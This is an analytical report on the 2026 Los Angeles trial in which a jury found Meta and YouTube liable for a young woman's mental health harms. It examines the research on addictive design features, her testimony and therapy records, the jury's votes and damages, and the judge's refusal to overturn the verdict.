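| Users must interact with each post before scrolling on | More attention to each post, but frustration |

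The most important result, on autoplay, comes from a randomized experiment that Dong and colleagues describe alongside research on Netflix viewers. Turning autoplay off doesn't remove any programmes, so the difference in viewing must come from the feature. The result also supports Judge Kuhl's reasoning that a feature can have an effect of its own. Even on Netflix, to which Li compared YouTube, viewers have reported that autoplay kept them watching longer than they intended.

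Lukoff and colleagues found that YouTube's autoplay and recommendations made people feel less in control, while search and playlists helped them watch more deliberately. This fits both sides' accounts of YouTube, since Li described a viewer who arrives looking for a particular song and Lanier described one who stays for whatever comes next.

The Twitter experiment suggests that not every such feature may add hours. Its marker resembled the "you're all caught up" message that Instagram once showed. People felt more in control with the changes but spent as long on the app as before.

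Meinhardt and colleagues tested ways of interrupting infinite scroll. For seven days, 104 people used an Android app that detected continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes, the app did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the picture gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The last two intensified over about three and a half minutes.

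The pop-up got people to stop soonest, but those who ignored it at first quickly came to dislike it. Ratings of the fading picture were steadier. The type of interruption mattered little for people with good self-control, while impulsive people responded best to the pop-up. Since children's self-control is still developing, this suggests that a plain reminder shown to everyone might have helped some of them. But the study tested only prompts to stop, so it shows which worked best and not how long people would have scrolled without one. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

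The other experiments have the same gap, as they measured time, attention or people's sense of control. Dong and colleagues add that such research has mostly studied adults. In their own study, 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 described their thoughts while trying out privacy and safety settings. They often left dense or unclear settings unchanged. Eleven is too few to generalise from, and one of the four researchers has done paid expert work in social media cases. But the result is a reason to doubt that telling young users to turn a feature off is enough.

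### Two readings of the same evidence

Researchers who find a causal effect rely partly on timing. Twenge uses Monitoring the Future, a survey given to American 12th graders every year since 1976 and to younger pupils since 1991. Loneliness and depressive symptoms rose suddenly in the early 2010s, as social media was spreading on smartphones. She thinks no other explanation fits the dates nearly as well. But many things changed for teenagers in those years, and a national trend cannot show which of them affected a given child.

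Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch make a similar case on a global scale. In a chapter for the World Happiness Report, due out a week after closing arguments in K.G.M.'s trial, they considered whether the spread of social media in the 2010s was a major contributor to young people's declining well-being (Haidt and Rausch, 2026). *The Case Against Social Media*, published by After Babel, sets out seven lines of evidence as if for a court, including what parents, teachers and clinicians say they have seen.

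Using several kinds of evidence is a strength, because a flaw in one kind doesn't necessarily affect the others. But a mother who sees her daughter grow miserable over her phone can't know how the girl would have felt without it. Twenge, Haidt and Rausch have also kept shared reviews of the research since 2019, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

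Sceptics start from the size of the effects. They can point to the tiny correlation Orben and Przybylski found, and to Telzer's cautious 2025 paper, which recommended objective measures of use. Some also test the argument from timing. If social media were driving the decline, well-being should have fallen most where its use spread fastest. In *Declaration of Adam Sieff* (2024), Sieff gave the court in another case a paper in which Matti Vuorre and Przybylski examined Facebook's spread in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. But averages for whole countries could miss harm to a minority of teenagers, just as national trends could exaggerate it.

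### What the studies support about general causation

The two camps disagree less than their language suggests about what K.G.M. had to prove. Kuhl considered it enough that social media could cause harm in "some subset of the population", but the National Academies report, which Goldfield disputed, was about the population as a whole.

Social media could seriously harm a few teenagers and still have a small average effect. Suppose it lowers the well-being of 5% of teenagers by one standard deviation, a large drop, and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by only 0.05 of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call trivial. A tiny effect on everybody could produce the same average, so the average does not prove that a badly harmed group exists. Cingel argued that studies estimating the effect on each teenager separately find a sizable group whom social media harms.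 Those studies address the right question, though estimates for one person can be unreliable when they are based on a few weeks of answers.

K.G.M.'s theory depended on two causal claims. The first is that features such as autoplay make people use an app for longer or with less control. Experiments support this fairly well, at least for adults and for some features. The second is that such use harms mental health. The experiments in which people cut down their use support this, as do the studies in which compulsive use came before the symptoms. Nobody appears to have tested both claims together by changing one feature for teenagers and following their mental health for months.

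The studies make it more likely than not that heavy, compulsive use can contribute to anxiety and depression in some young people, and that design features can contribute to such use. The evidence on body dysmorphia is weaker. A brief worsening of body image after looking at altered photos is far from a psychiatric disorder, and the best evidence concerns photos that other people posted.

The published studies also provide weaker evidence about YouTube, because most of them treat social media as a single category. Ramin Mojtabai, a Tulane University psychiatrist and another of the plaintiffs' experts, cited research specifically on YouTube, which found that using the site had both good and bad effects on loneliness and mental health.

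## K.G.M.'s testimony, health records and use of the apps

The jurors had to decide whether Instagram and YouTube had harmed K.G.M., using her testimony, her therapists' accounts and the companies' records of her use. She took the stand on 26 February 2026, in the third week of the trial, and Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones began cross-examining her later that day.

### A childhood on the apps

K.G.M. began watching YouTube at 6 on an iPod Touch. *What social media addiction looks like*, by Duffy and Delouya, reports that she liked videos about lip gloss collections and Animal Jam, an online game for children. She opened her own account at 8 by giving a false age. Courthouse News' *Plaintiff testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that she had uploaded 240 videos by the age of 10 and 360 by the time of the trial. She therefore posted about two-thirds of her videos by the age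 of 10, which fits YouTube's claim that her use later waned, though upload counts don't show how much she watched.

K.G.M. testified that she joined Instagram at 9, so the age of 11 given by Michigan Public is probably wrong. Her mother had set a password to stop her from installing apps, but the phone was a hand-me-down that had had Instagram on it before, so K.G.M. could download the app again without the password. California Insider reports that Instagram did not then ask new users for a date of birth. By the time her mother found out, three or four years later, K.G.M. had 15 Instagram accounts. Her mother made her leave the phone in the living room at night, but K.G.M. said she took it back once her mother was in bed.

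K.G.M. told jurors that she was on Instagram when she woke up, after school and late at night. Teachers sometimes reprimanded her for scrolling at school, according to Bloomberg Government. At 20, while working as a personal shopper at Walmart, she still slipped away to the bathroom to look at the apps. When Mark Lanier asked why she didn't stop, she answered, "I just can't be without it."

That answer is hard to reconcile with her pretrial testimony. YouTube's lawyer Luis Li told jurors that in 2025 she had said she did not consider herself an addict at the time. Anna Lembke, the Stanford addiction specialist, said that children very rarely recognise their own addictions, but in 2025 K.G.M. was an adult and was already suing over an addiction.

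### What she said the features did to her

K.G.M.'s most specific evidence was about autoplay on YouTube. She said she would decide to stop after one more video, "but then it would autoplay and I would be on for hours". On Instagram, where videos played in an endless stream, she said she always wanted to see the next one. In her account, autoplay kept her watching after she had decided to stop, which is the kind of harm the jury could count. This evidence relies on one person's memory of her childhood, and she stood to win money from the case.

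K.G.M.'s lost sleep is harder to blame on the defendants. According to Los Angeles Superior Court Judge Kuhl's November 2025 ruling, K.G.M. testified that endless scrolling on TikTok had interfered with her sleep. She also said she used Instagram at night, so it may have contributed, but at least some of the harm came from TikTok, whose owner had settled.

K.G.M. once turned off YouTube's notifications, but she turned them back on because she wanted to know what people were saying and who was liking her video. Li advised viewers who dislike a feature to turn it off, and this episode supports both sides. The setting worked and she chose to reverse it, but it offered little protection if she could not bear to leave the notifications off.

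Her evidence on likes is more persuasive because it covers what she did as well as what she remembers feeling. As a child, she opened extra accounts to like her own posts and urged her mother and sister to like her videos. According to *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), she also used a service that gave her likes in return for liking other people's photos. She did all this years before she sued. When a video got little reaction, she said, she felt that it was stupid or she looked bad.

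K.G.M.'s lawyers unrolled an almost 35-foot banner of photos she had posted on Instagram, and she said "almost all" of them had a filter. In an early YouTube video, she apologised to viewers for her appearance and said she looked fat. The video shows that she disliked her looks at a young age, but not why. A therapist's notes from 2019 are better evidence of a link to filters. They record that she broke down crying when she saw photos of herself that another pupil had taken without a filter.

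K.G.M. said the apps had caused her to lose friendships, hobbies and sleep, had hurt her schoolwork, and had contributed to depression, anxiety, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. She said she still has social anxiety and body dysmorphia and spends three to four hours getting ready each morning.

Lanier asked K.G.M. whether she had felt this way before joining social media, and she said no, according to Namibian Sun. She said her anxiety and depression began when she was 9 and 10. Few adults can say much about their moods before the age of 6, which is about when she started using YouTube, so her answer is better evidence about Instagram than about YouTube. By her own account, she had used YouTube for about three years before the anxiety began.

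The timing of her anxiety fits with when she joined Instagram, which already had likes, notifications and photo filters. Infinite scroll and autoplay probably came later, so on Instagram they could have worsened her anxiety but are unlikely to have started it.

### Sixteen hours in a day and 29 minutes on average

In their opening statements, all three sides cited data on K.G.M.'s use of the apps. The figures in the table come from Claims Journal (2026). Each total in brackets is the YouTube average multiplied by the number of days in five years.

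| Measure | App | Figure | Side that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest use in one day, March 2022 | Instagram | 16.2 hours | K.G.M. |
| Average viewing from 2020, over five years | YouTube | 29 minutes a day (about 880 hours) | YouTube |
| Average viewing of videos suggested by autoplay, same period | YouTube | 4 minutes 9 seconds a day (about 126 hours) | YouTube |
| Average viewing of Shorts, same period | YouTube | 1 minute 14 seconds a day (about 38 hours) | YouTube |
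| Share of her likes, comments and shared posts | Four apps | TikTok 71%, Snapchat 15%, Instagram 12%, YouTube 2% | Meta |

The 16 hours and the 29 minutes do not conflict, because they describe different apps. A log for a single app can also contain a very high peak and a low average. Suppose a girl uses an app for 16 hours on one Saturday, 2 hours on each of five other days, and 10 minutes on each of the remaining 24 days of a 30-day month. Her total is 16 + 10 + 4 = 30 hours, an average of an hour a day. Lawyers could truthfully tell a jury either that she spent 16 hours on the app in one day or that she spent 10 minutes on it most days.

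Averaged over five years, the 16.2 hours K.G.M. spent on Instagram on her heaviest day would add only 32 seconds to her daily use. A low average is therefore compatible with occasional days of compulsive use, though one day of very heavy use doesn't show that such days were common. Lanier said the Instagram data showed K.G.M. scrolling for hours every day. That claim matters more than the record day, which could have had an unusual cause. K.G.M. supported Lanier's claim by telling jurors that she had wanted to be on Instagram all the time and feared missing out when she was not, according to The Republic.

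YouTube's averages have larger gaps. K.G.M. had deleted her viewing history from before she was about 15, so Li must have based his statement that her use peaked at 8 on something other than the log. The log also left out anything she watched without signing in, including everything from her first two years on the site, when she had no account. Duffy and Delouya describe the data as coming from her logged-in account, but she had opened at least nine others, and viewing on those would be missing unless YouTube added it.

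Still, K.G.M. had to prove her case, and missing data do not prove heavy use. For her later teens, the log is good evidence that she spent a small part of her day on YouTube, unless she often signed out or switched accounts. Her mother's original lawsuit did not name YouTube, Luciano-Adams reported, and the plaintiff's side added it months later. The omission is consistent with the log, but it is weak evidence of light use by itself because lawyers have many reasons for choosing whom to sue.

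Meta's figures on likes, comments and shared posts suggest that K.G.M. was most active on TikTok. They are weaker evidence of how much time she spent on each app, because someone can watch 200 videos without interacting with any of them. Infinite scroll and autoplay encourage this kind of passive watching. The figures also don't show that Instagram was harmless, since its 12% share could still be a lot of interactions if the total was very large.

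### What the clinicians said

K.G.M. had more than 260 mental health treatment sessions. Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt told jurors they would find no more than 20 records that mentioned social media, whether positively or negatively. Li said that K.G.M.'s roughly 10,000 pages of medical records mentioned YouTube once, when a therapist noted that she used a video to help her sleep when she was anxious.

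| Witness | Contact with K.G.M. | View of her |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Burke, therapist | About six months in 2019 | Social media was a contributing factor |
| Alison Pratt, therapist | Five years from 2020 | Social media contributed, along with several other things |
| A psychiatrist who treated her | Years before the trial | Family conflict was the main cause |
| Kara Bagot, plaintiff's expert | A few hours, plus her records | She was addicted, and the addiction and other stresses worsened each other |
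| Sonia Krishna, defence expert | Three hours, plus more than 200 records | She used the apps heavily but was not addicted |

Burke was a trainee at a school district when she treated K.G.M., then 13. She first diagnosed generalized anxiety disorder, then changed the diagnosis to social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers called Burke as a witness, and she testified that events on the apps could "make or break" K.G.M.'s mood and that K.G.M. had once deleted herself from a social media page but then returned.

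Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis* (2026) reports that Burke had no opinion on whether Instagram caused K.G.M.'s anxiety and body dysmorphia. Burke had never worked out how long K.G.M. spent on social media each day. Meta's lawyer went through Burke's notes for about three hours, pointing to in-person bullying, stress at school and trouble at home. Most mentions of social media in the notes were about K.G.M. feeling she could be seen there, when she felt she had no place at home or school.

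Jurors heard Pratt in a recorded deposition. According to Pratt's notes of a January 2021 session, K.G.M. blamed school, having no friends, her family and COVID for her sadness, and did not mention social media. Three months later, according to Luciano-Adams, K.G.M. reported panic attacks and named social media and her family as contributing factors. Pratt never diagnosed an addiction, but believed that social media had contributed to K.G.M.'s anxiety and depression.

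Both of K.G.M.'s therapists named social media as a cause. A Meta spokesperson's statement that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause" is accurate only because it says "the cause" rather than "a cause". The psychiatrist told jurors that K.G.M.'s struggles came primarily from "significant" family conflict, which leaves room for smaller causes, according to Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026).

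K.G.M. said she never told her clinicians about her overuse because she expected them to tell her to leave the apps, which she didn't want to do. That is a believable thing for a teenager to hide, and it would explain why the records contain so little about social media. It also makes the records less informative, but their lack of detail is not evidence of addiction. Burke also said that social media addiction was not yet a widely recognised idea in her field, so a therapist in 2019 may not have thought to ask.

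Bagot found signs of addiction in the same records, though she admitted she had not seen the words themselves there. The defence pointed out that other professionals had spent hundreds of hours with K.G.M., an objection that also applies to Krishna. Each side chose its own expert, so the views of the people who treated K.G.M. deserve more weight on what was wrong with her.

Krishna argued that K.G.M.'s illnesses would have been the same without social media. According to Luciano-Adams, she said K.G.M.'s daily school attendance showed that she was not impaired. Attendance is weak evidence of this, because K.G.M. says she spent her lessons watching videos. Krishna was more convincing about K.G.M.'s grades, which she said improved in high school after K.G.M. got help with her learning disabilities. K.G.M. was still using Instagram heavily in those years, so the apps were probably not the main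 reason for her earlier poor grades. However, her body dysmorphia and social anxiety did not go away.

Lanier told Krishna that all the earlier therapists and doctors had said social media contributed in some way. She replied that they "never once did an intervention for social media". Her answer suggests that they did not see it as the most urgent problem, though they may still have thought it harmful.

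A bigger weakness for K.G.M.'s case was that the therapists spoke of social media in general. That included TikTok and Snapchat, as well as the online bullying she complained about to Burke, for which the jury could not hold the companies liable. To conclude that Instagram's design contributed to her harm, jurors had to rely on her own account of the features and on Bagot's testimony.

### Trouble at home and at school

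Meta attributed K.G.M.'s problems to other causes, some of which predated her use of any app. Her father moved out when she was 3, and her learning disabilities were on record from kindergarten. Krishna said K.G.M.'s anxiety had also begun before she used social media, which contradicts K.G.M.'s own account. Meta also cited later bullying at school and the serious illness of her older sister, who attempted suicide when K.G.M. was 13.

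Jones focused on K.G.M.'s mother. She played recordings K.G.M. had made of her mother shouting at her, and K.G.M. agreed that her mother had hit her a few times over maths homework. K.G.M. had said that morning that she would not now call her mother's conduct abuse or neglect. Under cross-examination, she accepted that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive around the time K.G.M. was harming herself in sixth grade.

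Jones also pointed K.G.M. to the transcript of her 2025 deposition nearly 20 times. At trial, K.G.M. tended to say that a particular family event had affected her mental health little or not at all. In the deposition, she had often said the opposite. She explained she "may have misspoke at times". She also said she used to exaggerate conflicts with her mother online to get attention.

These contradictions hurt her because they concerned causation, where she most needed jurors to trust her. She had a financial reason to play down her family's role, but she may also have been protecting her mother, whom she still lives with.

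Some of Meta's explanations also fit poorly with the dates. Pratt listed the pandemic as a factor, but Burke diagnosed social phobia and body dysmorphia in 2019, so both conditions began before it. Jones showed K.G.M. a 2023 text message about her mother's comments on her eating, but those comments came about four years after the diagnosis. The remarks her father used to make about women's bodies may be a better explanation, as K.G.M. admitted that they had affected how she saw herself.

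School staff also testified for the defence. *Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a vice principal and a counsellor at K.G.M.'s high school recalled problems at home and disciplinary incidents but did not recall any problem with social media. The counsellor called her "a very likable young lady", which did not seem to fit her lawyers' description of a withdrawn girl. But likable people can have social phobia, and staff may not see how much a pupil uses social media if she hides in the bathroom to scroll.

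Family conflict and social media use overlapped in K.G.M.'s home, though Meta treated them as rival explanations. She said most of her arguments with her mother were about the phone, and Pratt also recalled fights over it. If compulsive use led to fights and the fights made her anxious, a therapist might write "conflict with mother" and leave out what started it. Some of the family conflict in her records may therefore have begun with the apps, but app use cannot explain her father's absence or the shouting in the recordings, which K.G.M. said was mostly about chores.

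### Did Instagram help her cope?

Both defendants suggested that K.G.M. had turned to their platforms for relief. She agreed with Jones that Instagram had at times been a "positive outlet" where she could share her feelings and connect with people. Dinzeo reported that when she was sad, she posted and felt better for a while, especially if she received likes and comments. In one post, she apologised for her sad videos and called them her "small way of coping". She enjoyed making and editing videos and hopes to work as a social media manager.

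These benefits were real, and a lonely child without Instagram might have had nothing in its place. They complicate Lanier's account of a happy child whom the apps made ill. But relief that lasts only while the likes arrive also gives a child a reason to keep checking. K.G.M. told the companies' lawyers that her phone let her "avoid everything". An app can comfort a child for an evening and still leave her worse off after several years, particularly if it replaces sleep and friends.

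K.G.M.'s wish to work in social media proves less than Meta implied, because someone can be good at making videos, want to be paid for it and still have been harmed by the app where she learned to make them.

### A vulnerable child and a small cause

Lanier accepted that K.G.M.'s childhood had been hard. In his closing argument, he showed jurors a picture of a lion and a herd of gazelles and said that lions go after the weakest. He argued that her childhood had only weakened her against an "addiction machine" (Clough, 2026, *Social Media 'Lions' Hunted Plaintiff Like Gazelle, Jury Told*).

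This argument uses Meta's evidence against Meta. If a girl with no friends at school and a frightening home needs approval more than other children do, she may find a like button harder to resist. The Project MYST findings on adverse experiences are consistent with this. The lion is a poor comparison in one respect, because lions choose their prey, and K.G.M.'s negligence claim did not require proof that anyone had targeted her. Vulnerability also makes harm from Instagram more likely but does not prove that it happened, since a vulnerable child may fall ill without using the app.

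Lanier brought out a cupcake to explain the substantial factor test, saying that it contained very little baking soda but would not have risen without it (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*). This is a good answer to Meta's claim that a lifetime of hardship cannot be reduced to one factor, because K.G.M. did not have to show that her hardship had only one cause.

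The cupcake comparison does not help with the harder question of whether the apps' design features harmed K.G.M. Bakers know what baking soda does because they have made cakes without it, but nobody could observe K.G.M. growing up without infinite scroll or beauty filters. Based on her therapists' views and her own behaviour as a child, it is more likely than not that social media worsened her anxiety and preoccupation with her looks. The evidence that Instagram's features did so is weaker, though the filters and her pursuit of likes give the claim some support. The claim about YouTube's features depends heavily on years for which no log survives.

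### Would a warning have helped?

K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service, and Meta did not dispute that she and her mother, Karen, had never seen a warning about the app's safety. The main evidence that a warning would have helped came from Karen. K.G.M.'s lawyers ran out of time to call her as a witness, so on 6 March they read jurors part of her 2025 deposition.

Karen said she had not thought social media would be a problem and had only recently learned how to text. She learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She said she would never have given K.G.M. a phone if she had known earlier.

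Karen's behaviour at the time gives this claim some support, although it is an easy claim to make after a child has been ill for years, and she had filed the original lawsuit. She had tried to block new apps with a password, and she later took the phone out of her daughter's bedroom at night. She did this without any warning, so she might well have gone further if she had been warned.

Other evidence makes Karen's account less certain. She testified that she had not known her daughter was on social media, yet K.G.M. said she had asked her mother to like her YouTube videos. Karen may not have thought of YouTube as social media, and YouTube itself said at trial that it was not. K.G.M. also got around both of her mother's restrictions. She first watched YouTube on an iPod, so refusing her a phone would not have prevented her early use of the site.

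The warning also had to reach Karen, but K.G.M. joined Instagram at 9 without telling her mother, so a message on the sign-up screen would have gone only to the child. Meta would have had to put the warning somewhere parents look, or make public statements that journalists and schools passed on. Brook Istook, a social media safety expert and the last witness for K.G.M., told jurors that both companies played down the risks and made it harder for parents to supervise their children. She said Meta had known since 2015 that teenagers used secret accounts to avoid their parents, and had run a project to increase the number of such accounts.

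A warning to K.G.M. alone would probably have achieved little. She said she still uses beauty filters, although she tries to avoid them because she knows they will make her feel worse about herself.

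## How the jury and the judge weighed the evidence

The jurors began deliberating on 13 March 2026 and returned their verdict on 25 March, after about 43 hours over nine days. They found against both companies on every question. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* notes that a New Mexico jury took only a day to find against Meta that same week, in a case on different claims.

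### A disagreement about one defendant

By Friday 20 March, the jurors had indicated they were discussing money. On Monday, they sent Judge Kuhl a note saying they had "difficulty coming to a consensus regarding one defendant", according to The Jakarta Post (2026). FOX 11 Los Angeles reported in *Jury deadlocked in landmark Meta, Youtube social media addiction trial* that Kuhl warned of a partial retrial for that defendant if they could not agree. They reached agreement two days after sending the note.

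The note did not name the defendant. YouTube is the obvious guess because the evidence against it was thinner, but no juror has confirmed this. It is also unclear what the jurors disagreed about. It may have been whether the company was liable at all. But they had already started on damages, and the damages form had a separate question about malice for each company, so they may have disagreed about that instead.

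One juror, who gave his name as Matthew, later played down the disagreement. He said the deliberations took so long because the jury went through every witness and asked what each had contributed "in both directions", according to The Standard's *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate*. Disagreement and careful review could both explain the length, since going through the witnesses carefully would also bring out disagreements.

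### The answers and the votes

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on both the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta and the court's form for YouTube. The table gives the reported votes, which were the same for both companies.

| Question | Meta | YouTube | Reported vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was it negligent in design or operation? | Yes | Yes | 10–2 |
| 2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harm to K.G.M.? | Yes | Yes | 10–2 |
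| 3. Did it know, or should it have known, of the danger to minors? | Yes | Yes | 10–2 |
| 4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger? | Yes | Yes | Not given separately |
| 5. Did it fail to warn adequately? | Yes | Yes | 10–2 |
| 6. Would a reasonable platform have warned? | Yes | Yes | Not given separately |
| 7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harm to her? | Yes | Yes | Not given separately |
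| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 9–3 |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $900,000 | 9–3 |
| Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Yes | Yes | Not given separately |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $900,000 | 9–3 |

Most of these vote counts come from the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the votes on knowledge of the danger and failure to warn, and Baehr (2026), in Fox News' live coverage, reported the vote on punitive damages. Huamani and Ortutay reported that the same two jurors consistently dissented on liability, so the missing counts for questions 4, 6 and 7 were probably also 10–2.

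A Meta spokesperson stressed that the jurors "were not unanimous", but this had no legal effect because nine votes were enough. Two jurors rejected liability and three voted against the damages, so at least one juror who opposed the damages had found the companies liable. One more vote against the damages would have left the award undecided.

The votes on liability were the same for both companies, even though the case against Meta was much stronger. Ten jurors may have found both cases convincing, or evidence about Meta may have influenced how they saw YouTube. The Monday note is some evidence against such influence, because it shows that the jurors were considering the companies separately.

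### What the $3 million and the 70% mean

The jurors had to put a single figure on K.G.M.'s harm and did not have to separate lost earnings from distress. A juror who gave her name as Victoria said they had started from an average salary and projected it over 40 years, after first considering 60. They also took into account what work K.G.M. could realistically do.

News reports differ on which award this method produced. The Standard connects it to the $3 million in compensation, Baehr to the punitive damages, and Daily Journal to the $6 million total. The Standard's version fits the arithmetic best, because $3 million over 40 years is $75,000 a year, not far from an average American salary, while $6 million would be $150,000 a year.

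For lost earnings alone, $75,000 a year would be too much, because it assumes that K.G.M. will never earn anything, and she already has a job. The jurors more likely used a salary as a rough yardstick for the whole injury, including distress such as years of anxiety, which juries have no precise way to value.

The 70% and 30% divide responsibility between Meta and YouTube alone, because the damages *Verdict Form* had lines only for those two companies and the percentages had to add up to 100. They do not mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s illness. Suppose a juror thought that K.G.M.'s home life was 60% responsible for her troubles, Instagram 20%, TikTok 10% and YouTube 10%. The form had no place for the first and third of these causes, and keeping Instagram at twice YouTube's share would give about 67% for Meta and 33% for YouTube, close to what the jury decided. The split is therefore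 compatible with a belief that both apps were minor causes. It also shows that the jurors held Meta more than twice as responsible as YouTube, which matches the difference in the evidence.

### The punitive phase

The jurors had found "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, so they stayed to decide whether to award punitive damages, and how much. California's Civil Code defines malice to include despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety, so a company can act with malice without intending to hurt anyone.

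Each party had 20 minutes to speak. Kuhl told the jurors that shareholders' equity, what a company owns minus what it owes, was about $217 billion at Meta and $415 billion at Google's parent company. Mark Lanier brought out a jar of 415 M&Ms, one for each billion dollars of the Google parent's equity, and removed a few to show how little the company would miss the money. He called the conduct "reprehensible to a generation".

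Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, reminded jurors that they could punish the company only for what it had done to K.G.M. and argued that Meta was "on the right path" on safety. Luis Li, a lawyer for YouTube, pointed to parental controls, limits on notifications and the children's version of the service, some of which were more than a decade old. He said they were "not perfect" and told K.G.M. that YouTube was sorry for what she had suffered. Lanier dismissed the safety tools as "band-aids".

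The jurors took about 40 minutes to award another $3 million, split between the companies in the same proportions as before. This brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

The punitive damages were tiny relative to the companies' wealth. For a household with $200,000 in savings and property, Meta's would be equivalent to just under $2 and YouTube's to about 43 cents. Lanier had asked for an amount that the companies' boards would notice. The jurors may have taken Schmidt's reminder seriously, or they may have been unable to get nine votes for a larger amount. The financial threat to the companies comes from the thousands of other suits.

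### What jurors said had persuaded them

Matthew, who was the foreman, and Victoria spoke to reporters after the verdict. Matthew said no single piece of evidence had decided the case: "It was all the evidence combined to tell this story." Victoria said that Mark Zuckerberg had changed his testimony back and forth, which "didn't sit well with us", and that he should have known what he was going to say before he took the stand.

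Her criticism probably hurt Meta on the questions of carelessness and malice, since Zuckerberg had testified about the company's goals and its treatment of young users, and jurors may distrust a witness whose answers shift. But he knew nothing about K.G.M.'s childhood, so his performance was not evidence that Instagram had made her ill, and it was not evidence against YouTube.

Victoria also said the jury had looked at K.G.M.'s history and asked what the platforms had in place to prevent harm. This suggests it mattered to the jurors that many of the safety tools arrived late, and that they gave some weight to what a careful company would have done at the time.

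Victoria, one of the jurors, said they wanted the companies "to feel it". Another juror, Matthew, said in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) that they had tried to keep emotion out of the deliberations and had "stuck to following the law". Wanting a company to feel an award is a proper reason for punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter, but not for increasing compensation. Victoria's remark does not make clear which award she meant. Either way, it is of little use to the companies in challenging the verdict, because California's Evidence Code does not let courts overturn a verdict based on jurors' accounts of their own reasoning.

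Both jurors described the disagreements as civil. Victoria said the group got on well even with those who rejected the majority's decision, and Matthew said that every opinion "carried weight". Neither explained why two jurors had voted against liability. The dissenters might have blamed K.G.M.'s family, doubted that social media can cause such illnesses, or thought that the posts had done the damage. Knowing their reasons would help other plaintiffs a good deal, because each would be a different weakness in the case.

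In their reported remarks, neither Matthew nor Victoria discussed the published studies or the experts, or named a design feature. The two jurors spoke briefly outside the courthouse and could not fully recount 43 hours of discussion, so the omission does not show that the jury ignored the science.

### Which feature did the jurors blame?

No one outside the jury knows which features the jurors blamed. The first question on each verdict form was whether the company had been negligent "in the design or operation" of its platform, so a juror who blamed only autoplay or only the filters could answer yes. No question on the forms mentions features such as autoplay and infinite scroll or requires that the company acted knowingly, although the Daily Journal reported that the jurors had to decide whether the companies "knowingly engineered" such features to foster addictive use.

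The ten jurors in the majority therefore did not need to blame the same feature. Four of them might have blamed notifications, three the beauty filters and three autoplay, and the verdict form would look the same. Jurors may also have thought that the features were dangerous only in combination, which is roughly how K.G.M.'s lawyers presented the case.

The forms are just as general about the injury. The second question was about "harm to K.G.M." and did not separate anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and compulsive use. A juror could have believed that YouTube made her lose sleep but had nothing to do with her body dysmorphia.

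The general wording follows from Kuhl's earlier view that harms from different features of one platform are not separate claims. It also made the verdict easier to reach, because nine jurors might never have agreed on a particular feature. But the verdict gives little guidance to anyone else. An engineer at Instagram cannot tell from it whether removing infinite scroll would have been enough, and another plaintiff who blames only notifications cannot say that a jury has already found them harmful.

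### The test for overturning a verdict

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl for a new trial and for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which a judge rules for the losing side despite the jury's decision. The two requests have different tests, which affects how much readers can learn about the evidence from her answer.

On the first request, a California judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won. She can overturn the verdict only if no substantial evidence supports it, and she cannot decide which witnesses to believe. Evidence is substantial if it is solid enough for a reasonable juror to rely on, and one believable witness can provide it. For example, if a jury believes a cyclist who says a traffic light was red over five drivers who say it was green, the judge must accept that, even if she would have believed the drivers.

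A judge of the same court called a new trial a "creature of statute" in an unrelated case (rulings.law, *Tentative Ruling*, 2025). The losing side therefore has to prove one of the grounds that the legislature has listed, such as insufficient evidence. On that ground, the judge can weigh the evidence and doubt witnesses, but she can order a new trial only if she is convinced that the jury clearly should have decided differently.

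Kuhl denied both requests on 9 June 2026. According to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), she found ample evidence for the verdict and for the punitive damages. Her ruling means that a reasonable jury could have found for K.G.M., not that she would have done so herself, although her refusal of a new trial suggests that she did not think the jury was clearly wrong.

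### What Kuhl found on cause, warnings and disregard

Kuhl wrote that the evidence was "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design features were a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harms, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center. Her denial of YouTube's motions left the jury's finding on causation in place for that company too. The legal test explains these outcomes, which may look stronger than the underlying evidence. Once jurors believed K.G.M.'s testimony that autoplay had kept her watching for hours and Dr. Bagot's opinion that such features had contributed to her illnesses, both counted in full. The test did not require an experiment that separated the effects of the features from those of the posts.

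The test matters even more for YouTube, whose log recorded only light use by K.G.M. A judge weighing the evidence herself might have found that log decisive, but the jurors could accept Lanier's explanation that it was incomplete, together with K.G.M.'s account of her childhood. When Kuhl considered whether to set the verdict aside, she could not replace the jurors' view of that dispute with her own.

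Kuhl found that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms to minors from Instagram's features. Proving that a warning would have changed anything was harder, and depended heavily on the deposition of the plaintiff's mother. The Law Center quotes no passage on that issue or on YouTube's warnings. Kuhl denied the motions, which left the jury's findings on both issues in place.

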